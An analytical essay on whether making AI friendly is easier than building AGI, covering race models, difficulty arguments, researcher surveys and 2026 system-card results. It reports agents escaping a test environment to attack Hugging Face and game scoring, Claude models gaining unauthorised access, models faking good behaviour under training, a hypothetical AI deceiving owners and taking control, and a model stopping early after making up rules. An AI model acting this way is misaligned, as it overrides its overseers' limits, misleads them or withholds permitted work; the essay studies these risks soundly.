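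Other writers use "safety tax" for the extra cost of running a safe system once it exists. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* argues that expensive, specialised AI agents may be necessary for fewer than 1% of tasks, the ones that could lead to a catastrophe. If such an agent cost ten times as much as an ordinary one and did 1% of the tasks, the total bill would rise by only 9%. That would make companies more willing to use safe systems, but it wouldn't make those systems easier to invent. The argument is therefore evidence about whether a solution would be adopted, not about the difficulty ratio.

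### Developers who compete

In the two-project model, whoever builds the AGI uses the friendliness researchers' solution once it is finished, but a real developer in a hurry might not. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens when precautions slow a developer down.

Each of the *n* teams in the race has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everybody, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

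Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing to an equally careful rival is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But it also has a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now riskier, which costs ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, at

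*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at total safety if μ is at least *en*. The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*.

With μ = 2 and maximum enmity, two teams take full precautions. Five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity between the five reduces that to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. They would also direct research towards approaches where taking risks adds little speed.

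This model has no difficulty ratio, but μ has a related role. Full safety always lowers a team's score by one point, so a large μ means that this reduction is small compared with the differences in ability between teams. Yudkowsky's argument that a careless project gains no great lead amounts to assuming a large μ. How large μ must be for teams to take full precautions depends on the competition. Ten fully hostile teams do so only if μ is at least 10, which the premise that friendliness is the smaller job doesn't guarantee.

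The risk also depends on what the teams know about each other's capabilities. With two fully hostile teams and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if no team knows any capability, including its own, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if every team knows them all. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a close rival takes risks to stay ahead. But when enmity and μ are both low, it can be safer for every team to know all the capabilities than to know only its own. Extra teams can slightly reduce the risk if capabilities are private and μ is high, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

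A participant in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, objected that developers already have some reason to make their AI safe, since it has to work in the real world. If that is right, the earliest precautions may not slow a team down, and subtracting all of *s* from its score overstates its incentive to skip them.

Later economic models mostly confirm that more competitors mean more danger. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. But competition can also cause delay. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a firm may hold back to learn from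 its rivals' experiments at their expense.

Competition affects the hiring policy too, because developers may respond to better safety by going faster, as drivers may when their cars become safer. *Notes on risk compensation* models this for a single lab choosing how capable a system to deploy. In the simplest version, each extra unit of capability reduces the chance of survival by a fixed percentage, and doubling the safety work halves that percentage. If the lab considers life without AI as bad as a catastrophe, it responds by deploying a system twice as capable, and the chance of survival stays the same. If it considers life without AI better than a catastrophe, extra safety work can lower the chance of survival, because the lab then deploys a system it would otherwise have thought too dangerous. These results depend on the lab always wanting more capability. If there is a limit to how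 much it can benefit, safety work eventually helps.

In the two-project model, such a response would mean that hiring 50 friendliness researchers changes the date AGI arrives. If the AGI field grew from 1,000 to 1,500 people because the work now seemed safer, AGI would arrive in 20 years, and the friendliness work, which would take 30 years, would again finish too late.

Gan estimates this effect with a model of three competing labs. The labs start with 5% of their computing power devoted to safety and 50% to capability research, and the chance of a catastrophe is 75%. Gan takes that 75% judgment from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Requiring every lab to devote 25% to safety lowers the chance only to 53.6%, partly because the labs raise capability research to 75% of their computing power. If the labs also shared a limit on capability research, the chance would be 4.1%. But such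 limits are severe in this model. With safety at its original 5%, the best common limit allows capability research only 0.06% of computing power and stretches an 18-month period to 69 months.

Extra safety work does better relative to slowing AGI when there are no competitors. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that controls one lab and limits how much service its customers can lose. The lab can take computing power for safety from its customers, which leaves the AGI date unchanged, or from capability research, which delays it. At the baseline limit, taking it only from customers and using more of it early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best rule tested that also slows capability research lowers it by less than one additional percentage point. So how much slowing adds depends heavily on how much safety work people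 can do and whether anyone controls the race, as well as on the difficulty ratio.

Competing developers may race ahead of safety even if it is advancing quickly. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time, while safety advances at a fixed rate that is slower than a firm's full speed. Both firms risk a disaster whenever the more capable one gets ahead of safety. They race if that risk is low, the leader waits for safety to catch up if it is high, and either outcome is possible in between. Faster safety progress makes waiting more likely, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

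Fudenberg and Koh also find that waiting is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest systems for a while, because a cheating firm can build up a lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that information usually makes a race more dangerous. The results probably differ because teams in Armstrong's model choose a safety level once, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can keep responding to each other. Openness is more useful when a developer who sees a rival speeding up still has time to respond.

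## Step 3: Weigh the arguments about which problem is harder

The two-project model depends on the relative difficulty of the two projects, which nobody has measured. People's views about it come mostly from general arguments about minds, values and software, several of which predate any AI system that could have tested them.

### A capable system already knows what people want

One argument for the simplicity premise starts from how much a dangerous machine would have to know:

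1. An AGI clever enough to be dangerous must have an accurate model of the world, and people are part of the world.
2. It will therefore know what people want, and giving it that knowledge is part of the capability problem.
3. All that remains is to make its goal refer to what it already knows. That takes only a pointer to the knowledge.
4. So friendliness takes much less work than general intelligence.

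An AI researcher on LessWrong objected that worried people imagine a machine that can outwit the whole human race, yet thinks it is making humans happy by putting them on a dopamine drip while they all tell it to stop. He argued that a machine this confused would fail at many other things, including preventing people from turning it off.

Rob Bensinger, who later worked at MIRI, answered this kind of argument in a 2013 essay about a genie that knows what you meant but doesn't care. The machine with the dopamine drip can know that people object and still have a goal that gives their objections no weight. A commenter compared it to a program meant to hit tennis balls that calculates each ball's path correctly but, because of one wrong instruction, dodges every ball. Teaching the program more physics would only make it better at dodging, because the instruction would still be wrong.

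Bensinger also pointed out that programmers have to write the goal while the system is still too simple to understand a phrase like "be friendly", so they can't ask the finished superintelligence how to write its starting code. By the time the system understands the phrase, it is already pursuing whatever they wrote and has no reason to replace it.

This refutes the view that understanding a value amounts to having it. It is a weaker objection to the third step, which says only that connecting the goal to the knowledge is easy. Bensinger accepted that a few lines of code that made an AI truly care about its programmers' intentions would solve the friendliness problem. A commenter replied that writing those lines would still be far easier than writing out the intentions themselves. That seems right, so the disagreement is about how hard those lines are to write.

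Language models learn in a different order from the one Bensinger pictured. They first learn what people mean from huge amounts of text, and developers train them to behave well afterwards. Matthew Barnett revived the pointer argument on this basis in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, and it answered in plain text. Barnett suggested that developers would soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome was bad and use its answers as an adequate substitute for a definition of human values. He claimed that specifying those values, which he remembered MIRI treating as a serious difficulty, looked easier than expected, though he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about them.

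One objection is that GPT-4 can tell us what people say they value when asked, but by "human values" MIRI meant what people would want after ideal reflection. Another is that training may not make a system care about human values. Suppose training produces a system that wants something unrelated to people and understands that it must score well to get it. It will score well, so training will put no pressure on that goal to change.

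In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett grants that GPT-4 might be faking good behaviour but finds it more plausible that such behaviour generalises in AI systems much as it does in people. He adds that evaluating something is usually easier than producing it. Most people can tell a good meal from a bad one without being able to cook one. But this helps only while people can judge what the system has done, and a plan by a system much cleverer than its judges may look fine to them whether or not it is.

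If the pointer takes less work than the knowledge it points to, the difficulty ratio is below 1. This is one of the few arguments that compare the two problems directly, but its supporters assume that the pointer takes less work and have not shown it.

### A modest standard may be enough

Christiano said on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021) that he uses "alignment" narrowly, to mean that an AI is trying to do what you want it to do. If that is enough to keep people safe, friendliness may be simple.

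Christiano explained why it might be enough in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. He aims to leave the next generation of minds, most of them AIs, in a situation about as good as ours. If one of those AIs later builds a hostile AI, he counts that as its failure rather than his. He compares the task to breeding a docile, friendly animal slightly smarter than humans, which he thinks might work. By his account, MIRI answers that the animal wouldn't stay friendly if its intelligence changed radically. He doesn't see why it would need to, since it could help people breed a slightly smarter friendly animal, and so on.

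*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes a similar view from Tobias Baumann, who gives narrow alignment about a 90% chance of success, or 80% after allowing for thoughtful people who disagree. Baumann argues that designers have complete freedom over how the machine works, need only one approach to succeed, and face nobody trying to stop them from finding it. But an AI that already has the wrong goals might well try to stop them, or at least hide that anything is wrong.

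Anyone who relies on this standard has to believe that each generation of AIs will pass friendliness on to the next.

### Clean problems are usually easy or impossible

Yampolskiy also quotes Christiano's rule of thumb that clean algorithmic problems are usually either solvable in ten years or provably impossible. Nobody has proved friendliness impossible, so perhaps it needs about a decade of serious work.

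The wording comes from Shah's newsletter summary in *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*. Christiano was less precise in the interview itself, saying that if you generate algorithm problems at random, many are impossible. Of the others, many take a year of effort, and many of the rest take "10 or a hundred years". The summary that AI Impacts published with the transcript gives the figure as 100 years. Christiano mentions factoring large numbers as a problem that people have worked on for a very long time, getting a bit better each time without reaching a clean solution.

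Shah accepts the rule for clean problems but doubts that AI risk is one. Nobody can state the problem of AI risk formally without using intuitive ideas like "optimization" or "trying to do something". Christiano himself thinks messy problems can take much more work, because they tend to involve many separate tasks. Building general intelligence looks like a messy problem, and people have been working on it since the 1950s.

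Even if the ten-year rule were reliable, it would give only a length of time. We still wouldn't know how many people did the work or how long AGI would take. But Christiano makes a good point when he says that researchers often poke at a problem, get nowhere, and then solve it after ten years of effort. He thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that people will solve alignment on paper in advance. A small, young field's failure to solve friendliness so far is weak evidence that the problem is enormous.

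### Friendliness adds requirements

People who think friendliness is harder often start from the extra requirements that it puts on a design, which a careless team can ignore.

Joshua Fox and Sotala, in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (2013), shared Legg's doubt that the Singularity Institute could perfect its theory first and still build the first AGI. They expected the first AGI to be a big, messy system built from imperfect techniques, so they wanted people to work on imperfect safety measures for imperfect machines. They preferred a 40% chance of achieving a method that is safe 40% of the time to a 10% chance of achieving perfect safety. Multiplying 40% by 40% gives the rough method a 16% chance of a good result, compared with 10% for the perfect one.

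Yudkowsky replied that people had often brought him ideas that they thought had a 40% chance of working, but that he knew had no chance. In the example, the rough method is the better choice only if it is safe at least 25% of the time.

He illustrated the problem with an AI that rewrites its own code a billion times. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the AI's goals, corruption is practically certain. Keeping the total risk to 1% would require a risk of about one in a hundred billion per rewrite. Somebody content with a rough method would never work through the problem in enough detail to notice this. In the interview with AI Impacts, Christiano answers that only a few large modifications will happen before the AIs are clever enough to make our work on the problem obsolete. Ten modifications with a 1% risk each would give a total risk of just under 10%.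 Much of this disagreement therefore depends on how many risky modifications there are.

Others in the discussion proposed several layers of protection, each of which could fail. If three layers each fail half the time, independently, all three fail only one time in eight. But a very intelligent machine might find one weakness that defeats them all. Yudkowsky thought such layers were useful mainly as a sign that developers should abandon an approach. He thought it suicidal to correct the AI after an alarm and carry on.

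He allowed that he might someday find a way to add friendliness to an AI not designed for it, which he compared to making Google Maps play chess with its route-finding algorithm. But he suspected that anyone who seriously tried would find it "harder than building the surrounding AI yourself". That would put the difficulty ratio above 1 when safety is added last. In 2001 he had put the ratio at a tenth for a system designed to be friendly. If both figures were right, adding safety late would be over ten times as hard as designing it in, though he had become more pessimistic in general by 2013.

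Yudkowsky is surely right that vague plans feel easier than detailed ones. But his evidence that every rough method fails is mostly his own experience of bad proposals, and others can't easily check it. The argument from added requirements also doesn't establish how much work those requirements add, which is what the simplicity premise is about.

### Human values are complex

People care about many different things, and a powerful system that pursues some of them while ignoring the rest could produce a terrible world. This seems to imply that a safe goal has to be long and nearly exact, and that almost every possible goal would fail. In one version of the argument, an exact specification of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes, and changing a few of them sharply reduces the value of the resulting world.

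A small error in an AI's goal matters more when the AI is better at pursuing that goal. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers optimised an AI for a learned approximation of what they wanted. Results on the true measure improved at first, then got worse as the optimisation grew stronger.

Bensinger thought intelligence was different because developers can approach it gradually. An AI that is slightly better than people at improving AI can build on that advantage, while a half-good AI editing its own morality is at least as likely to make itself worse as better. Wei Dai added that an almost friendly AI could be worse than an indifferent one. A machine that cares about paperclips might kill everyone, but one with a slightly wrong idea of what matters to people might fill the universe with suffering. If he is right, the imperfect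 safety that Fox and Sotala wanted carries this risk.

In reply to the small-target argument, Christiano points out that only a tiny fraction of all possible programs do your taxes, yet people still write tax software. Similarly, hardly any of the 2^8000 possible 1,000-byte files are useful programs, but a programmer can write a useful one in an afternoon. The size of the target indicates how hard the problem is only if you are choosing at random.

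How hard it is to make AI friendly depends on how well developers can select for the behavior they want. Christiano thinks they might fail because they have no test for whether an outcome was right, or because they can't tell an AI that does the right thing from one that is pretending to. He put the odds that a non-trivial problem exists at about two to one, but warned that he had made up his numbers and would give different ones if asked again.

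The complexity of human values is a good reason not to write them out by hand, but a much weaker reason to think that making AI friendly is harder than building general intelligence. General intelligence is complex too, and a system that learns about people may acquire most of the detail of their values without anyone specifying it.

### The decisive test may come only once

1. Developers can safely test their methods only on systems too weak to do serious harm.
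2. A method that works on weak systems may fail on strong ones, because only strong ones can deceive or overpower people.
3. The first failure with a strong system may be impossible to undo.
4. So the method has to work the first time, under conditions in which nobody has tried it.

One example is a button that rewards an AI for acting morally. The button works well while the AI can't outwit its owners. Later, the AI has a reason to tell them that the rewards have made it moral, whether or not they have. Later still, it takes control and turns all available matter into reward buttons.

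Yampolskiy repeats the claim that people will get only one chance at the hardest version of the problem, though they may have several attempts at easier ones. He also quotes Yudkowsky, who said in 2016 that the problems he had looked at seemed limited in complexity, and that he would feel very relaxed if people had 200 years to work on them and no penalty for failing. Yudkowsky's pessimism therefore came largely from the deadline and the penalty, and the problem itself could be fairly small.

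Two LessWrong participants argued about what to do if practice is dangerous. One compared two plans. The first works 1% of the time and kills nobody along the way. The second has a 95% chance of killing everyone before it is complete and a 10% chance of working if they survive, so it succeeds only 0.5% of the time overall. The other participant answered that designing everything on paper has no chance, because people learn how to build large software by building it. They eventually agreed that nobody can practise on a series of full AGIs and that nobody will solve alignment without writing a lot of code.

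Christiano rejects the second premise in its strong form. He thinks researchers can almost certainly produce some failures on purpose in small systems and measure whether their remedies work. If deceptive AI turns out to be a real problem, he gives better than even odds that they can study it this way. This is most reassuring if each new system is only slightly more capable than the last, because the remedies then rarely have to work on a very different system.

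There may be only one test, which would leave a risk that extra staff might not be able to remove. But we can't tell from this which problem is larger.

### Part of the problem may be philosophy

Dai has long argued that part of the friendliness problem is unsolved philosophy. An AI trusted with the future has to act on some view of what is good for people and how to treat uncertain outcomes. Philosophers have disagreed about these questions for more than two thousand years. A machine can be very capable without the right answers, so only friendliness requires this work, and nobody can say how long it will take.

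MIRI's director partly agreed in a discussion with Dai, saying that friendly AI would probably require people to examine philosophical reasoning far more thoroughly than philosophy departments do. Bensinger noticed a related difficulty with training, which is that people can check against reality whether a machine has become smarter, but nobody has an answer key for ethical dilemmas.

People could try to avoid the philosophy by agreeing on a fair procedure for choosing an AI's principles. Großmann finds this more plausible than looking for one correct set of values, but objects that somebody still has to say what makes a procedure fair. Yudkowsky proposed having the AI work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. But an AI weak enough to be safe may not be able to do this, and one that can do it may be dangerous unless it is already friendly.

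Dai's argument is strong if "friendly" means fit to decide the whole future, but much weaker under Christiano's standard, because an assistant can try to do what you want without settling ethics first.

### No general test for friendliness

Some people argue that friendliness has no solution. If they are right, the difficulty ratio is infinite and hiring could never close the gap. Their best-known argument relies on Rice's theorem, a result in computer science.

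Suppose a program for adding two whole numbers, *a* and *b*, first runs another program, T, for *a* steps. If T has stopped by then, the first program outputs *a* + *b* − 1, which is wrong. Otherwise, it outputs *a* + *b*. It therefore always adds correctly if and only if T never stops. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop, so no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it adds correctly.

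Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs or no programs have. If the theorem covers friendliness, there is no general test for whether a program is friendly.

But people have built calculators that work without testing every possible program for addition, because they only had to write one program they could check. Similarly, developers need only one friendly AI that they can verify, and they might get it by designing it with verification in mind. A test can also be useful if it sometimes returns "don't know", as long as it does so mainly for contrived programs like the one above.

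Großmann also reports that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, is NP-complete. This means that with every known method, the computing time for the worst cases grows explosively as the networks get larger. He acknowledges that this is a worst-case result and that people may still be able to verify restricted systems. However, developers currently train large networks and inspect them afterwards, rather than building them to be checked. To escape the undecidability argument, developers would have to change how they build AI or find checks that work on trained networks. Either would be an added requirement, and it is unknown how much effort it would take.

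Yampolskiy collects many other arguments for impossibility and concludes that people can never fully control advanced AI. One is that even if somebody proved a program safe, another person could remove its safety features and distribute the altered copy, so nobody can control all AI everywhere. This is a serious problem for policy, because building one safe system doesn't prevent others from building unsafe ones, but it doesn't show that the first system was impossible. Yampolskiy himself says that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts, even if they never reach perfect safety.

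### Work that has no end

Großmann, a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, argues that nobody can solve alignment once and for all. He says human values do not define a single fixed target, since people disagree and change their minds, possibly in part because of AI. Even with a fixed target, he argues, nobody can guarantee that an AI will meet it in every situation, and AIs that each meet their targets can still do harm together.

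To support the second claim, he argues that rare failures add up. If an AI fails once in a million uses and handles a billion requests a day, it fails a thousand times a day. For the third claim, he cites an experiment with models trained to follow Anthropic's written principles for its Claude AI. Groups of these models achieved business goals better than single models but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann notes that this experiment and the similar ones he cites don't establish that the individual AIs were perfectly aligned to begin with.

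His case is more convincing against guarantees than against solutions that are good enough. Even if there are a thousand failures a day, most might be harmless. He replies that failures can spread and that nobody can identify every catastrophic risk in advance, but this doesn't show that unforeseen catastrophes are likely. He also includes many harms to society that are far less severe than the disaster in the four-step argument.

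If he is right that safety is an ongoing task, though, the difficulty ratio depends on the date. Suppose, using invented figures, that building the first AGI takes 30,000 researcher-years, while friendliness takes 3,000 before it arrives and another 500 every year afterwards. The ratio of friendliness work to AGI work is then 0.1 when AGI arrives and reaches 1 after 54 years. Capability research will also continue after the first AGI, so from then on it is more useful to compare how much work each requires per year.

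This is a problem for both policies. Großmann quotes MIRI's position that AI development should stop until somebody has solved the alignment problem. If nobody ever solves it for good, that halt never ends, but hiring more people can't finish the job either. The four-step argument can still hold in a weaker form, in which there are enough friendliness researchers by the time the first AGI is built to make it safe, and enough after that to keep up.

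### A direction without a ratio

None of these arguments gives a value for the difficulty ratio. Most are reasons to raise or lower an estimate, and whether the result is above or below 1 depends on the starting estimate. Someone who started at 0.01 could accept that values are complex, that the test comes only once and that safety adds requirements, raise the estimate twentyfold to 0.2, and still believe the simplicity premise.

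In his interview with AI Impacts, Christiano suggested that a thousand people working full time for 20 years could cut the risk from misaligned AI by about half. That is 20,000 researcher-years. The ratio of this safety work to AGI work would be about 0.67 if AGI takes 30,000 researcher-years, and about 0.07 if it takes 300,000. Christiano did not estimate how much work AGI would take, or how much more would be needed to remove the other half of the risk.

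The premise that friendliness is the easier problem is fairly plausible if a modest standard of friendliness is enough, AI improves in small steps and developers can see their mistakes, but it is doubtful if the first AGI must be fit to run the future and nobody can correct it. The arguments on each side are therefore partly about different situations, so counting them won't settle which problem is harder.

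Someone deciding how many people to hire may find it more useful to know how much the risk falls with more effort. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks it falls a great deal, perhaps to 7%, with significant investment in safety and the political will for international coordination. His figure assumes both, so it doesn't show how much investment alone would reduce the risk.

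## Step 4: Test the premise against evidence

Neither problem has been solved, so we can't calculate the difficulty ratio by adding up the hours each one took. We can instead estimate the total work each problem requires from how much work people have done so far and what share of the problem they have solved. For example, if 1,000 researcher-years have solved a third of a problem, the whole problem should take about 3,000, provided that the rest is no harder than the part already done.

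Published evidence covers these quantities only in part. Researchers have said how hard they think alignment is, and test results give some idea of how far each kind of work has come. It is harder to find out how much effort went into those results.

### What AI researchers think

The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* includes the most direct question about difficulty. In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, contacted people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied, and 1,274 of them answered the question about difficulty.

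They first read a summary of an argument by Stuart Russell. It says that an advanced AI's goals may not match human values, which are hard to pin down, and that any sufficiently capable system will try to stay in existence and acquire resources so that it can succeed at its task. AI Impacts then asked, "How hard do you think this problem is compared to other problems in AI?" The answers were:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
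|---|---|
| Much harder | 21% |
| Harder | 36% |
| As hard | 30% |
| Easier | 10% |
| Much easier | 3% |

So 57% thought alignment harder than other problems in AI, but they could still accept the simplicity premise. Those other problems are individual research problems, such as getting a robot to fold laundry, and building AGI means solving a great many of them. Suppose building AGI requires solving 100 problems that take 300 researcher-years each, and alignment takes 3,000 researcher-years. Alignment is then ten times as hard as any of those problems but a tenth of the work of building AGI.

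Taken literally, the answers lean toward the premise, though this probably reads too much into a multiple-choice question. If alignment is no harder than a typical problem in AI, and AGI requires solving many such problems, then alignment is the smaller job. The 43% who answered "as hard" or easier would have to accept the premise, and the other 57% could accept it too. But respondents had no unit for "hard" and no standard for success, and some may have been thinking of AGI as one of the other problems.

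The wording of a question can also change the answers a great deal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116, though the two events are nearly the same. If a change in wording can move a forecast by about 70 years, it could easily have changed the 57% too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

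AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, gives no new figure for the difficulty of alignment. AI Impacts may well have repeated the question, since its *FAQ* on the survey's methods describes the different rounds as very similar. Portfolio reports results from 1,580 researchers, about a tenth of those invited. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 10%, up from 5%. Equal shares, 34% each, preferred faster and slower AI progress.

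Others have given higher estimates of the danger. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts it above 10% within a decade, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Christiano, who previously defended some of the more hopeful arguments about alignment, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, as Chivers reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

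These are estimates of risk, which depends on staffing, competition and politics as well as difficulty. A high estimate therefore doesn't mean the person thinks making AI friendly is harder than building general intelligence.

### How far capability has come

Capability scores rose quickly in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March, the best AI model scored 0.5%. The foundation reports that Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the standard setup. On the research group Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026.

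We can't use either score to measure how much of the capability problem has been solved. The jump on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't mean AGI went from nearly untouched to almost two-thirds finished in six months, and nobody knows what score on Epoch's index would correspond to AGI.

Researchers looking at the same systems disagree about how much work remains to reach AGI. In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of them thought AGI already existed, while 52.4% thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough. If the first group is right, AGI arrived before friendly AI, unless present systems count as friendly. But if AGI still needs a breakthrough, the hardest part of building it may remain.

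### How far friendliness has come

Developers publish a good deal about how their models behave, mostly in system cards, which describe the tests they ran. The longest series of cards considered here is Anthropic's, which covers its Claude models.

In its card for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, Anthropic called the model broadly well aligned, with low rates of undesirable behaviour. The next version, Opus 4.6, had a similarly low rate overall, though Anthropic saw some increases. Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview, which followed in April 2026, the best-aligned model it had released "by a significant margin", according to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of that model's card. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures but not as well as the company's more capable recent models.

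This is evidence for the simplicity premise. If friendliness got rapidly harder as systems improved, the most capable models should behave worst, but in these comparisons they tended to behave better. This could also be because Anthropic puts more safety work into its strongest models, or because those models are better at recognising a test.

A model can also be risky even if it behaves well on average. According to *Section 4a*, Anthropic thought that Mythos Preview probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. A more capable model can do more harm on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. If the rate of misbehaviour halves while the harm from each case triples, the expected harm rises by half. Developers in that position have made progress on friendliness but need more progress than before.

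Over the summer, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It said that incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it more uncertain. Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low".

Opus 5.5's test results were mixed. It matched or beat Opus 5 on every test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. When Anthropic tested it as an agent, without the extra safeguards used in Anthropic's products, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and borderline security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Much of this testing measures whether strangers can misuse the model, not whether the model has aims of its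 own that conflict with people's.

OpenAI's results are also mixed. A Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr cites the analyst Michael Deng, who notes that OpenAI considers GPT-6 Astra safer than its earlier models but that it may also be less transparent. Developers read a model's written reasoning to find out why it did something, so if they can no longer follow that reasoning, they may see better behaviour but have less idea whether it will last.

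OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI could evidently make the model capable before it could make it dependable. But it found the problem in testing, before the public release.

In November, the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 described a different kind of failure. According to *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), a Russian news report, the model stopped without running the experiment in 63% of medium-difficulty sessions on open-ended research tasks. In repeated programming tests, it left feasible work unfinished in 6–13% of medium and hard sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic said that unfinished work may come from excessive caution,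 because in long sessions Claude sometimes makes up rules and follows them too strictly. Changing its instructions and the software around it reduced the early stopping.

An assistant that stops too early is much less dangerous than one that won't stop. But Christiano defines an aligned system as one that tries to do what you want, so stopping too early is still an alignment fault, and it shows that developers can overshoot. In the blog post *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment remained "low".

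Developers have also reduced faults they already understand. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI systems doing this research on ten such faults. The paper uses public benchmarks and automated audits, which only approximate how models behave in real use. It also doesn't test whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks.

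### Unauthorised actions in 2026

Several AI systems broke into real computer systems in 2026 while their developers were testing them. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate. According to Smartmania, they found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and to outwit it.

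*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy developers use to train a model. The attack seems to fit that description, because the testers wanted to measure the agents' skills and many of the agents pursued the score.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In each case, Anthropic or its testing partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. The models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models. Because these incidents began with human error, they are weaker evidence of bad goals than a deliberate escape would be. But the models failed to cope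 with false information about where they were, which a friendly system should be able to do.

Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The fourth case was in transcripts it had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Four cases in 481 million is about one in 120 million, but in most of those transcripts the model probably had little opportunity to break into anything. Three in 141,000 is one in 47,000, which is closer to the rate when the model has an opportunity. Neither rate includes an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported separately.

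These incidents show that the work of making AI friendly is unfinished, but not how much remains, because a single mistaken training instruction or a deep flaw in the whole method could produce the same break-in.

### Progress depends on effort as well as difficulty

Far more people work on capability than on friendliness. That alone could explain why capability has advanced so fast while friendliness still fails, so the pattern doesn't show that friendliness is the harder problem.

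In the easy case of the two-project model, AGI needs 30,000 researcher-years and friendliness needs 3,000. If people have done 15,000 researcher-years of work on capability and 5% as much, or 750, on friendliness, capability is half finished and friendliness only a quarter finished. An observer would see friendliness lagging badly, even though it needs only a tenth as much work as AGI.

To work backwards from what the observer sees, let *W*_F and *W*_A be the work done so far on friendliness and AGI, and let *p*_F and *p*_A be the shares solved. Each total is the work done divided by the share solved, so

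*F*/*A* = (*W*_F/*W*_A) × (*p*_A/*p*_F).

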